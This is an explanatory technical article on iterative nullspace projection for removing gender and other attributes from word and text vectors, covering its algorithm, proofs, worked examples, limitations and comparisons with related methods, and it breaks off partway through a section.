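# Iterative nullspace projection: removing linear information from neural representations, and how its results vary between runs

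## Attributes hidden in neural representations and early attempts to remove them

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a method for removing one chosen kind of information, such as a person's gender, from the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes for words, texts or images. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced it in *Null It Out* (2020) as a general tool, but they tested it mainly on gender and race, with hiring and loan decisions in mind. Researchers still compare newer methods with it. For example, *GGSS* (2026), a paper on reducing racial bias in models that generate text about images, includes INLP among its baselines.

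### How a vector comes to carry gender

Language software represents each word or text as a list of numbers, a vector, called its representation or embedding. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular set of word vectors with 300 numbers for each of three million English words and phrases. A program called word2vec had computed them from Google News articles, using only which words occur together. Words of similar meaning get vectors that lie close together, and the difference between two vectors often stands for a relation. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

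A simple way to turn a text into a vector is to average the vectors of its words. Suppose each word vector has two numbers instead of 300, with "she" at (3, 1), "he" at (−3, −1) and "nursing" at (1, 1). A biography containing only "she" and "nursing" averages to (2, 1), and one containing only "he" and "nursing" averages to (−1, 0).

A linear classifier decides by a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the rule "woman if the sum is above zero", the woman's biography scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and the man's scores −0.6, so the classifier gets both right. If the pronouns are deleted, both biographies become (1, 1) and score 1.4, so the classifier labels both as women's. The coordinates for "nursing" reflect how often it appeared near "she" in the texts behind these imaginary vectors, even though its dictionary definition has no gender.

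### Why a profession classifier may use gender

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, use the term protected attribute for a factor, such as gender or race, that a decision should not take into account. Leaving the attribute out of the input does not stop it from affecting the decision. They imagine a collection of CVs, half of them from managers, in which few of the managers are women. A classifier trained to spot managers makes fewer mistakes on that collection if it favours men, and it can tell who is a man from many cues in the text.

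De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured the effect on real text. They collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, cut off the opening sentence that names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. Their measure of bias is the TPR gap, where TPR stands for true positive rate: the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. For an occupation $y$ and an attribute with two values $z$ and $z'$,

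$$\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} = P[\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=z,\, Y=y], \qquad \mathrm{GAP}_{z,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{z',y},$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $Z$ the person's gender. A classifier that saw only which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier found. Anyone who recruited with it would have made an existing imbalance worse, and the same pattern ran across the occupations: the fewer women in a job, the worse the classifier did on them relative to men.

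De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The gaps shrank, though some remained large, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. New classifiers still predicted the subject's gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on data where guessing gives 50%. Words such as "husband" and "mother" revealed gender, as did many weaker cues. So many words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

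Large language models now do some of this screening, and the direction of the bias has mostly changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares thirteen models on résumés and finds that ten favour women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and one, the old GPT-3.5-turbo, favours men. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that interview rates differed by up to 12% once the prompt contained realistic details such as a company's name and culture, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Anonymous résumés do not solve the problem either, because hobbies and activities were enough to hint at gender in tests of 18 models by Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026).

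### Linear guardedness, and how it differs from fairness

If deleting words does not work, one can try to delete the attribute from the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues define success for a set of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$, each with a label $z_i$ for the protected attribute. The attribute is guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class predicts $z_i$ from $x_i$ better than always guessing the most common label. It is linearly guarded if this holds for the class of all linear classifiers. In a set with 60% men, for example, no classifier that uses a weighted sum of the coordinates may predict gender with more than 60% accuracy. *LEACE* (2023), a later paper on erasing concepts from vectors, defines guardedness similarly, requiring that no classifier outperform a constant function.

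Linear guardedness is a condition on vectors and does not guarantee fair decisions. A nonlinear classifier may still find the attribute, so the protection extends only to systems that apply a linear layer to the guarded vectors. Even full guardedness, against every possible classifier, would not be enough to close the gap in true positive rates (TPR) between groups. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it would if the data are evenly balanced. Their argument works for demographic parity, which requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate, but it fails for true positive rates. For example, a representation could consist of a single digit that is the correct answer for every man and a coin flip for every woman. If half of each group is qualified, ones and zeros are equally common among men and women, so no classifier can predict gender from the digit. A decision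 that follows the digit still recognises all the qualified men but only half the qualified women. Ravfogel and colleagues expect guardedness to correlate with fairness measures but do not promise that it will satisfy them.

Whether an attribute is guarded also depends on which examples are considered. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be guarded across all professions together but still readable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that when a binary attribute correlates with a binary task label, vectors cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task label unless they lose all linear information about the task. In the paper's chest X-ray example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. After a method had guarded the vectors overall, classifiers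 could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Projecting out a hand-chosen direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the observation that gender lies largely along one direction in their word vectors. To find it they wrote down ten pairs of words, among them she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the direction that best accounts for the ten differences. Call that direction $g$ and give it length one. An orthogonal projection then moves each vector $w$ to the nearest point that has no component along $g$:

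$$w_{\perp} = w - (w \cdot g)\, g.$$

In the small example above, take $g$ = (0.6, 0.8), the weights of the gender classifier. The vector (2, 1) has a component of 2.0 along $g$, so projection moves it to (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The old classifier now gives this vector, and every other projected vector, a score of zero. Projection also lowers the rank of the set of vectors, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Here the rank falls from two to one because all the projected points lie on a single line. Losing one dimension matters much less when the vectors have 300.

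Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the projection to every word outside a list of 6,449 that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", and rescaled the resulting vectors to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally far from both. They had a program generate 150 analogies to "she is to he" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. A majority of the workers judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotyped before these changes and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

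This apparent success relies on measuring bias by closeness to words like "he" and "she", which is almost exactly what the method sets to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked instead at the distances between the supposedly neutral words. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors and used a clustering algorithm to sort their treated vectors into two groups without any labels. The groups matched the original gender lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict the lean of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.88% after treatment, down from 98.25% before.

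The bias can still be recovered because the projection moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves most pairs of words about as similar as before, so "nurse" remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the method mostly hides the bias, and they warn that a résumé classifier could still learn from such stereotyped words to prefer men. Their classifier was nonlinear, so its 88.88% accuracy does not by itself show that *linear* information survived, but other evidence suggests that it does. In *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post on their own method, Ravfogel and Elazar removed the directions he–she, John–Mary and father–mother and still classified words by gender with 98.7% accuracy.

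Changing a model's decisions is a different goal from removing an attribute from its representations. Karvonen and Marks took the difference between a language model's average internal vectors for two groups, which gave one direction per attribute at each layer. They then moved every vector to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. This is good evidence that editing a single direction can change decisions a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the attribute was removed, because they measured hiring decisions and did not try to read the attribute back from the edited vectors.

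### Training against an adversary

The other forerunner of INLP leaves the choice of what to remove to training. An encoder, the part of a network that turns a text into a vector, feeds two classifiers: one learns the task, and the other, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute. Training adjusts the encoder so that the task classifier does well and the adversary does badly. In symbols, the encoder $h$ and the task classifier $c$ minimise

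$$L(c(h(x)), y) - L(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)), z),$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $y$ the task label and $z$ the attribute, while the adversary minimises its own error $L(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)), z)$. Once the adversary is down to guessing, it is tempting to conclude that the vectors no longer contain the attribute.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether an adversary's failure to predict an attribute means the encoder has removed it. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets. The protected attribute was the author's race, with dialect as a stand-in. Both were evenly balanced, so guessing gives 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.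 Without any adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but far from all of it. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network no longer learned its main task.

Part of this result has not held up well. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the experiments on gender and age and then tested the attackers on new Twitter samples, blogs and reviews. On this new data the attackers mostly did no better than chance, even when the encoder had been trained without an adversary, so much of the apparent leak came from quirks of one data sample. The paper did not retest race. The methodological lesson still holds that one classifier's failure to find an attribute does not prove that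 another will fail.

Which classifier succeeds depends partly on chance. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights, so that anyone can repeat a run exactly. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten seeds and found 776 tweets, in a development set of about 10,000, that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly.

### Learned directions, removed by projection

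INLP combines the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues with the adversarial idea of using a classifier to find what to remove. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects all vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. It repeats both steps on the projected vectors until a new classifier predicts the attribute no better than chance. The result is a single projection matrix that can be applied to new vectors with one multiplication.

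Ravfogel and Elazar describe iterative nullspace projection as deterministic, in contrast to adversarial training, which is often unstable. The classifiers do fully determine the projection matrix, but they are themselves trained. One of the 2020 experiments used 300 in sequence, each fitted to what the earlier ones had left behind. How much does the result depend on chance when so many trained classifiers determine the directions to remove?

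## How the method builds its projection, round by round

Of the steps in a round of INLP, only the training of the classifier, including the choice of its examples, leaves room for chance.

### The steps of a round

The procedure takes a set $X$ of training vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and the set $Z$ of their labels for the protected attribute. The user also chooses the number of rounds $n$, ideally high enough that a classifier trained after the last round would do no better than guessing. The output is a square matrix $P$, and $Px$ is the guarded version of a vector $x$.

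```
INLP(X, Z, n)
    P = identity matrix              # changes nothing yet
    repeat n times:
        train a linear classifier W to predict Z from PX
        N = orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of W
        P = N P
    return P
```

For an attribute with two values, the trained classifier consists of a weight vector $w$ and an offset, a single number that it adds to every weighted sum. INLP ignores the offset, as Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, make explicit in their restatement of the algorithm. The offset is the same for every vector and so carries no information about any of them. After scaling $w$ to length one, the projection onto its nullspace is

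$$P_w = I - ww^{T}, \qquad P_w x = x - (x \cdot w)\,w,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to their gender direction $g$, with learned weights in place of a direction computed from ten word pairs.

Many projections would set the classifier's score to zero. Ravfogel and colleagues choose the orthogonal one because it moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. They call it the least harmful linear way to remove the information the classifier used.

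The biographies from the two-dimensional example can show two rounds at work if each gets a third number. Suppose the first classifier ignores that number, so that $w_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and take the biography $x = (2, 1, 1)$. Its score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$, and the projection moves it to

$$(2, 1, 1) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 1).$$

All projected biographies now lie in a plane, and $w_1$ gives each of them a score of zero. But the third number is untouched. If it tends to be higher for women, a classifier trained on the projected vectors can use it, and in the simplest case its weights are $w_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. The second projection then leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. The rank has gone from three to one, since every biography now lies on a single line. The two steps combine into one matrix:

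$$P = P_2 P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 & 0 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(2, 1, 1)$ by this matrix gives $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ directly, so the classifiers are not needed after training. A third round could leave only the zero vector, which would hide gender but be useless for any task.

For numeric attributes such as age, linear regression replaces the classifier, and after the projection the regression's weighted sum is zero for every vector. Statisticians have long used a related loop in partial least squares, a regression method that also finds directions related to $Z$ one after another. Partial least squares keeps the directions with the highest covariance with $Z$ as a compact summary, whereas INLP finds its directions with a classifier and discards them. Ravfogel and Elazar point out that INLP can also run in reverse, keeping only the removed part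 of each vector to isolate the attribute for study.

### Why later rounds do not undo earlier ones

A product of projections is not in general a projection. After the second step, a vector might regain some of the component that the first step had set to zero. For attributes with two values, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the loss is convex and training starts with all weights at zero and uses stochastic gradient descent. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises, and a convex loss has no local minimum worse than the best one. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights after each example. Under these conditions, the weight vectors from the two steps are orthogonal, so $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$ (Lemma A.1 in the paper).

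When a linear classifier trains on example $x_i$, its weights change by a multiple of that example's vector, $\alpha_i x_i$. In the second round, every example lies in the nullspace of $w_1$, so any sum of their multiples does too. Weights that start at zero therefore never gain a component along $w_1$.

This argument depends mainly on the weights starting from zero. The adjustment is a multiple of the example for any smooth loss that depends on the weighted sum, whether or not the loss is convex. Convexity lets training reach the best classifier. A penalty on large weights has the same effect as starting from zero. A component of $w_2$ along $w_1$ would increase the penalty without changing the score of any projected vector, so the best $w_2$ has no such component. Ravfogel and colleagues used a penalty of this kind when they trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which are fitted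 to find the widest gap between the classes, on word vectors.

Once the directions are orthogonal, the rest is short. Multiplying out the two projections gives

$$P_2 P_1 = (I - w_2w_2^{T})(I - w_1w_1^{T}) = I - w_1w_1^{T} - w_2w_2^{T},$$

because the remaining term contains the factor $w_2 \cdot w_1 = 0$. The order of the two matrices makes no difference, and applying the product a second time changes nothing. Every vector ends up in the intersection of the two nullspaces, where both classifiers give a score of zero. The same holds for $n$ rounds by induction. Each round removes at most one dimension, so vectors of rank $r$ keep a rank of at least $r - n$.

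In the small example, suppose the second classifier starts from the weights $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and has no penalty. No projected biography has a component along $w_1$, so training never changes that part of the weights, and the classifier may end at $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$. It makes the same predictions on the projected biographies as $(0, 0, 1)$ would. But scaling it to length one and projecting along it moves $(0.8, -0.6, 1)$ to $(0.5, -1, 0.5)$. The first classifier now gives this vector a score of $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.5$ instead of zero. The third number is only halved, and this happens for every biography, so a new classifier can use it as well as before. The round has removed no information, and the rank is still two.

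Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by not multiplying the projections at all. They use a formula by the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel, which for unit vectors reads

$$N(w_1) \cap \dots \cap N(w_n) = N\!\left(w_1w_1^{T} + \dots + w_nw_n^{T}\right),$$

where $N$ stands for the nullspace. To see why it holds, call the sum on the right $Q$. If $Qx = 0$, then $x \cdot Qx = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + \dots + (w_n \cdot x)^2$ is zero as well, and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is. The program therefore keeps a running sum of the matrices $ww^{T}$. In each round it computes the projection onto the nullspace of that sum and applies it to the *original* vectors. In the failed example, a vector orthogonal to both $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$ must have a third number of zero, so the biography lands on $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ after all.

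The formula also deals with the small rounding errors that build up when a program multiplies hundreds of matrices in a row. With the running sum, $P$ is a valid projection onto the intersection of the nullspaces even if the loss is not convex or training starts somewhere other than zero.

These results guarantee that none of the $n$ old classifiers works after the projection, but not that a newly trained classifier $n + 1$ would fail to predict the attribute.

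### How much distances change

Since similar words and texts have nearby vectors, a projection that scrambled the distances would do damage. For one round, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a limit on the damage (Lemma A.2). Let $d$ be the distance between two vectors $x$ and $x'$ before the projection along $w$, and $d^P$ the distance after it. Then

$$(d - d^{P})^2 \le (x \cdot w - x' \cdot w)^2.$$

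The projection changes the distance between two words by no more than the difference between their classifier scores, so words with the same score stay exactly as far apart. A strongly male-leaning word and a strongly female-leaning word may move much closer together.

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The projection removes one perpendicular component of the difference between the vectors, so the squared distance falls by the square of that component. For example, the biographies $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$ have scores of 2.0 and −0.6 under $w_1$, a difference of 2.6. The projection reduces their distance from $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ to $\sqrt{10 - 2.6^2} = 1.8$, a change of about 1.36, which is well within the limit.

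The lemma covers a single round. Over many rounds with orthogonal directions, the squared distance falls by the sum of the squared score differences. After the 300 rounds that Ravfogel and colleagues used in one experiment, the total reduction could be large even if each round changed little.

They also interpret the lemma as evidence that the projection affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the attribute. That is true only if $w$ encodes nothing else. A gender classifier uses any feature that helps predict gender, including medical vocabulary if most of the nurses in the data are women. The projection then removes information about that vocabulary too, which their interpretation counts as information about gender.

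### Attributes with more than two values

With $k$ classes, the classifier is a matrix $W$ with one row of weights for each class. Its nullspace is the set of vectors whose dot product with every row is zero, so a round can remove up to $k$ directions, or fewer if some rows are linear combinations of the others. Ravfogel and colleagues' published proofs cover only the two-class case, but the Ben-Israel formula also works for more classes if the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $W$ replaces $ww^{T}$.

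The number of directions removed grows quickly. For their main test on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds with three classes: male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. That could remove up to 105 of the 300 dimensions, although Ravfogel and Elazar mention 35 directions in their blog post. Mean Projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose instead, removes a total of $k - 1$ directions for $k$ classes, namely those that join the classes' average vectors.

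Grammatical properties have many more classes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which properties the language model BERT relies on to predict words. BERT's base version represents each word with 768 numbers. They removed one property at a time from the model's last layer, continuing until a linear classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

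| Property removed | Classes | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject or object) | 41 | 738 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 45 | 585 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 |
| Type of name (such as person or place) | 19 | 133 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 |

Removing grammatical relations took 18 rounds of 41 directions each, which left 30 of the 768 dimensions. In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words, and the number of directions removed for the same property reached 820. This is more than the vector has dimensions, so nothing was left to predict from. BERT's accuracy fell from 56.98% to 4.67%, and deleting 820 random directions gave the same figure, so this run provides no evidence about grammar. A later replication, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection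 or LEACE* (2025), found that INLP changed BERT's behaviour much more than Mean Projection or LEACE did, although all three made the properties about equally hard to read.

Combining several attributes makes the problem worse. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) used tweets labelled with the writer's gender, age, location and race, each with two values. They wanted to protect every group these labels can define, such as women, or older women outside the United States. Each attribute takes one of its two values or stays open, which gives $3^4 - 1 = 80$ groups. They trained a classifier for each group and stacked the weight vectors into one matrix, whose nullspace is the intersection of the separate nullspaces. The rank then fell by 80 a round, and after four rounds the ability to detect hate speech collapsed.

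Their remedy was to remove only one direction a round, the principal component of the stacked weights, which captures the most of what the 80 classifiers have in common. This gave a much better balance between accuracy and fairness. Subramanian and colleagues compared versions by how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate, averaged over the 80 groups, and by F-score, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Without any correction, the average deviation was 0.102, with an F-score of 0.806. INLP with all 80 groups reduced the deviation to 0.054, with an F-score of 0.737. INLP with the four attributes treated separately reduced it only to 0.076, at almost the same F-score. Models trained from scratch under fairness constraints did better still, but they require retraining the whole network.

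The method can also remove several properties in turn. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, did this with tense, gender, number and three other grammatical features in English, Spanish and Hebrew, and compared two versions. The first projects the vectors after each property, so the classifiers for tense, for example, may train on vectors from which number has already been removed, and the result depends on the order of removal. The second computes a projection for each property from the original vectors, then multiplies the matrices together.

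Projecting after each property removed more information about the features, but projecting at the end did better on a test of meaning. In English, classifiers identified the features with an average F-score of 92.80% on untouched vectors, 64.24% when the projection came at the end, and 46.39% when it followed each property. Levy and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still reflected meaning, for instance whether "bumped" stood out among "walked", "hiked" and "strolling". The odd word out in meaning was the outlier in 77.45% of the English cases on untouched vectors. Projecting after each property reduced this to 41.10%, while projecting at the end raised it to 88.70%.

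The second version may remove less information because it computes the directions for tense and number separately. These directions need not be orthogonal, and when they aren't, multiplying their projections can leave information readable, as in the failed three-dimensional example. Levy and colleagues mention that repeated multiplication may be numerically unstable, but non-orthogonal directions would cause this problem even with perfect arithmetic. Using the Ben-Israel formula to project onto the intersection of the nullspaces would avoid it, but the resulting projection would have a lower rank.

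### Placing the projection in a trained network

For word vectors, the guarded vectors are themselves the product. A network that makes decisions needs one more step. Such a network consists of an encoder, $\mathrm{enc}$, and a last linear layer $W$, which computes a score for each possible answer: $f(x) = W \cdot \mathrm{enc}(x)$. Ravfogel and colleagues first train the whole network on the task as usual. They run INLP on the encoder's output to obtain $P$, then freeze the encoder and train a new last layer $W'$ on the guarded vectors. The final classifier is

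$$f'(x) = W' \cdot P \cdot \mathrm{enc}(x).$$

The old layer $W$ would still run on the guarded vectors, but it was trained to use directions that are now missing, so keeping it could reduce accuracy. Retraining does not restore those directions. Two biographies that differ only along them now have identical vectors, so no later layer can distinguish them. The vectors may still encode the attribute nonlinearly, so Ravfogel and Elazar tell users not to put nonlinear layers on top.

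Retraining also weakens the case for the orthogonal projection. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if the last layer is retrained without a penalty on large weights, its predictions depend only on which directions the projection removes. An oblique projection, which moves vectors along a slant instead of to the nearest point, gives the same predictions if it sends the same directions to zero. Each projected version of a vector can be computed from the other by a linear map, which the new layer can absorb into its weights. The quality of the result in a retrained network therefore depends mainly on the directions that the classifiers found. The choice of projection still matters if training penalises large weights or if the layer isn't retrained.

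Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues released some of their matrices. In their code repository, *nullspace projection*, they explain that users should apply the matrix for BERT after layer 12, the last layer of the base version, and must retrain the linear layer that follows. They made this matrix by running 300 rounds on one collection of biographies, and they ask users not to treat the vectors it produces as gender-neutral.

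The projection protects much less when it is placed earlier in the network, because the layers after it are nonlinear. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, let the remaining layers run, and trained new classifiers on their output. Removing it from one of the first seven layers lowered accuracy in later layers by only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points for layers after the seventh. The pattern reversed for hidden words, which BERT has to work out from context. Removing part of speech from the second layer kept accuracy between 32.7% and 42.1% in all later layers, where always guessing the most common class gives 31.76%. The difference may arise because later layers have many other clues to a visible word's part of speech but few to a hidden word's.

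### Training each round on a single task class

The TPR gap compares men and women within a profession, but preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender across all biographies together does not prevent them from predicting it within each profession. For their experiments on fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to train each round's gender classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as the biographies of nurses. The resulting projection still applies to every vector in the collection.

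The guarantees still hold after this change. The proof of orthogonality requires only that the training examples lie in the nullspaces of the earlier classifiers, as the nurses' vectors and all the others do. The change may also do less harm to the profession classifier, a benefit that Ravfogel and colleagues do not discuss. A gender classifier trained on all professions at once can predict well by associating nurses with women and surgeons with men, and its weights then point partly along the direction that separates the two jobs. Removing that direction makes the profession classifier less accurate. Among nurses alone, profession does not help predict gender, so the gender classifier has to rely on other differences.

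The drawback is that each class gets only a share of the rounds. The biographies used by Ravfogel and colleagues cover 28 professions, so 300 rounds give each profession about eleven gender classifiers on average, and 100 rounds give each fewer than four. A random draw decides which professions get more classifiers and in what order they come up.

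## Why one classifier is not enough, and when the rounds stop

Three hundred rounds are a lot for an attribute with two values. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that several directions can each capture part of the relation between the vectors and the attribute, so a new classifier can often still predict the attribute after one projection. A more precise reason, from later theory, is that the direction that best predicts an attribute is usually not the one that must be removed to hide it.

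### Equal averages

*LEACE* proves that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same average vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

"Guarded" here means that, whatever convex loss one chooses, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than a constant guess.

If every class has the same average vector, no linear classifier can have a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the classifier's average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Because the classifier is linear, that average score is the score of the class's average vector. When all classes share the same average vector, this lower bound is therefore the loss of a classifier that gives every input the same score.

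The converse is easiest to see with two classes and the logistic loss, the usual loss for training a classifier that outputs probabilities. Start from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. If $p$ is the share of the first class and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two averages, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Unless the averages coincide, a small step along their difference lowers the loss, so a linear classifier can beat the constant guess.

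For two classes, a projection guards the attribute if and only if it sends the difference between the class averages, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, to zero. INLP succeeds once the span of the directions it has removed contains $\delta$. With $k$ classes, the differences between averages span at most $k-1$ directions.

This condition concerns loss, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness in 2020 by accuracy, and a representation can satisfy one without the other. Suppose every man has the value 0 on some feature, while three quarters of the women have 1 and the rest have −3. Both averages are zero, so training with a convex loss cannot improve on a constant guess. But the rule "woman if above 0.5" is right for all the men and 75% of the women. In unbalanced data, the averages can differ without any rule being more accurate than a constant guess. If 90% of a group are men, and a feature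 occurs in 20% of the women and 10% of the men, most people with the feature are still men, so always guessing "man" remains the most accurate rule.

Read literally, the accuracy definition is also very demanding when two classes are equally large. If no threshold on any weighted sum beats 50% accuracy, the classes have the same distribution along every direction. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, their full distributions are then the same, so nonlinear classifiers fail too. INLP does not achieve this, and in practice researchers check that newly *trained* linear classifiers fail, which is closer to the condition in *LEACE*.

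### A worked example with two correlated numbers

Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and each person's vector has two numbers. Within each group, both numbers follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The women's average is 1 higher than the men's on the first number and the same on the second, so $\delta = (1, 0)$.

The second number alone does not help predict gender, but it is useful to a classifier because it varies with the first number within each group. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels the variation they share. The variance falls from 1 to $1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. The groups' averages remain 1 apart, so accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. The best classifier has the weights $(1, -0.8)$. In general, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$,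 where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances within each group.

Projecting out $(1, -0.8)$ leaves a line along $(0.8, 1)$. The difference between the two groups' averages has a component of $0.8/\sqrt{1.64} \approx 0.62$ along this line, where the standard deviation is about 1.33, so a new classifier still gets about 59% right. Projecting out $(1, 0)$ instead leaves only the second number, which has the same distribution in both groups, so every classifier gets 50% right after a single projection.

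| Direction removed | Accuracy of a classifier with these weights | Share of the difference in averages left | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8) | 80% | 62% | 59% |
| (1, −0.4) | 76% | 37% | 56% |
| (1, 0) | 69% | 0% | 50% |

In this table, the less accurate classifiers give directions that hide gender better when removed. A moderate penalty on large weights could produce the middle row. Such a penalty pulls the solution from $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ towards $\delta$, and so does stopping the training early, since the first step from zero weights goes along $\delta$. Someone who tunes the classifier for accuracy may therefore need more rounds.

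In this example a second round removes the remaining line, and with it everything else. With more dimensions, the number of rounds depends on how unevenly the data spread. If each round uses the best classifier of the form $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, recomputed on the projected vectors, the directions removed after $m$ rounds span

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\ \Sigma^{-2}\delta,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{-m}\delta.$$

This span contains $\delta$ only when $m$ reaches the number of different variances among the data's principal axes on which the averages differ. The example has two such variances, 1.8 and 0.2. Word vectors with 300 dimensions may have 300, though most of the difference in averages can disappear after far fewer rounds. One round is enough when $\delta$ lies along a single principal axis, or when the data vary equally in all directions.

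### Support vector machines look at the boundary

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used linear SVMs, which have an additional problem. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, an SVM finds the widest gap between them, and only the outermost points of each class affect where that gap is. The other points, which may be the great majority, have no influence on the direction.

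Suppose there are ten women, one at (1, 2), one at (1, −2) and eight at (2, 1), and ten men, one at (−1, −2), one at (−1, 2) and eight at (−2, −1). The widest gap between the two groups lies between first coordinates of −1 and 1, so the SVM's direction is (1, 0). Moving the eight women anywhere else with a first coordinate above 1 would not change it. The projection leaves only the second coordinate, which is positive for nine of the women and negative for nine of the men, so a new classifier reaches 90% accuracy.

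When the classes overlap, an SVM allows some errors but penalizes them, and its direction depends on the points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Points well inside their own class's side have no effect on the direction, whereas the class averages depend on every point. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that one SVM projection of perfectly separable data guarantees that any later linear classifier will make at least one error, but this falls far short of guarding the attribute.

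### Losses for which INLP is optimal

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) asked when INLP removes the best possible set of directions. They treat erasure as a game in which one player picks a projection that removes $k$ directions and the other picks the best linear predictor on what remains. INLP optimizes only the predictor, then removes the directions that predictor uses.

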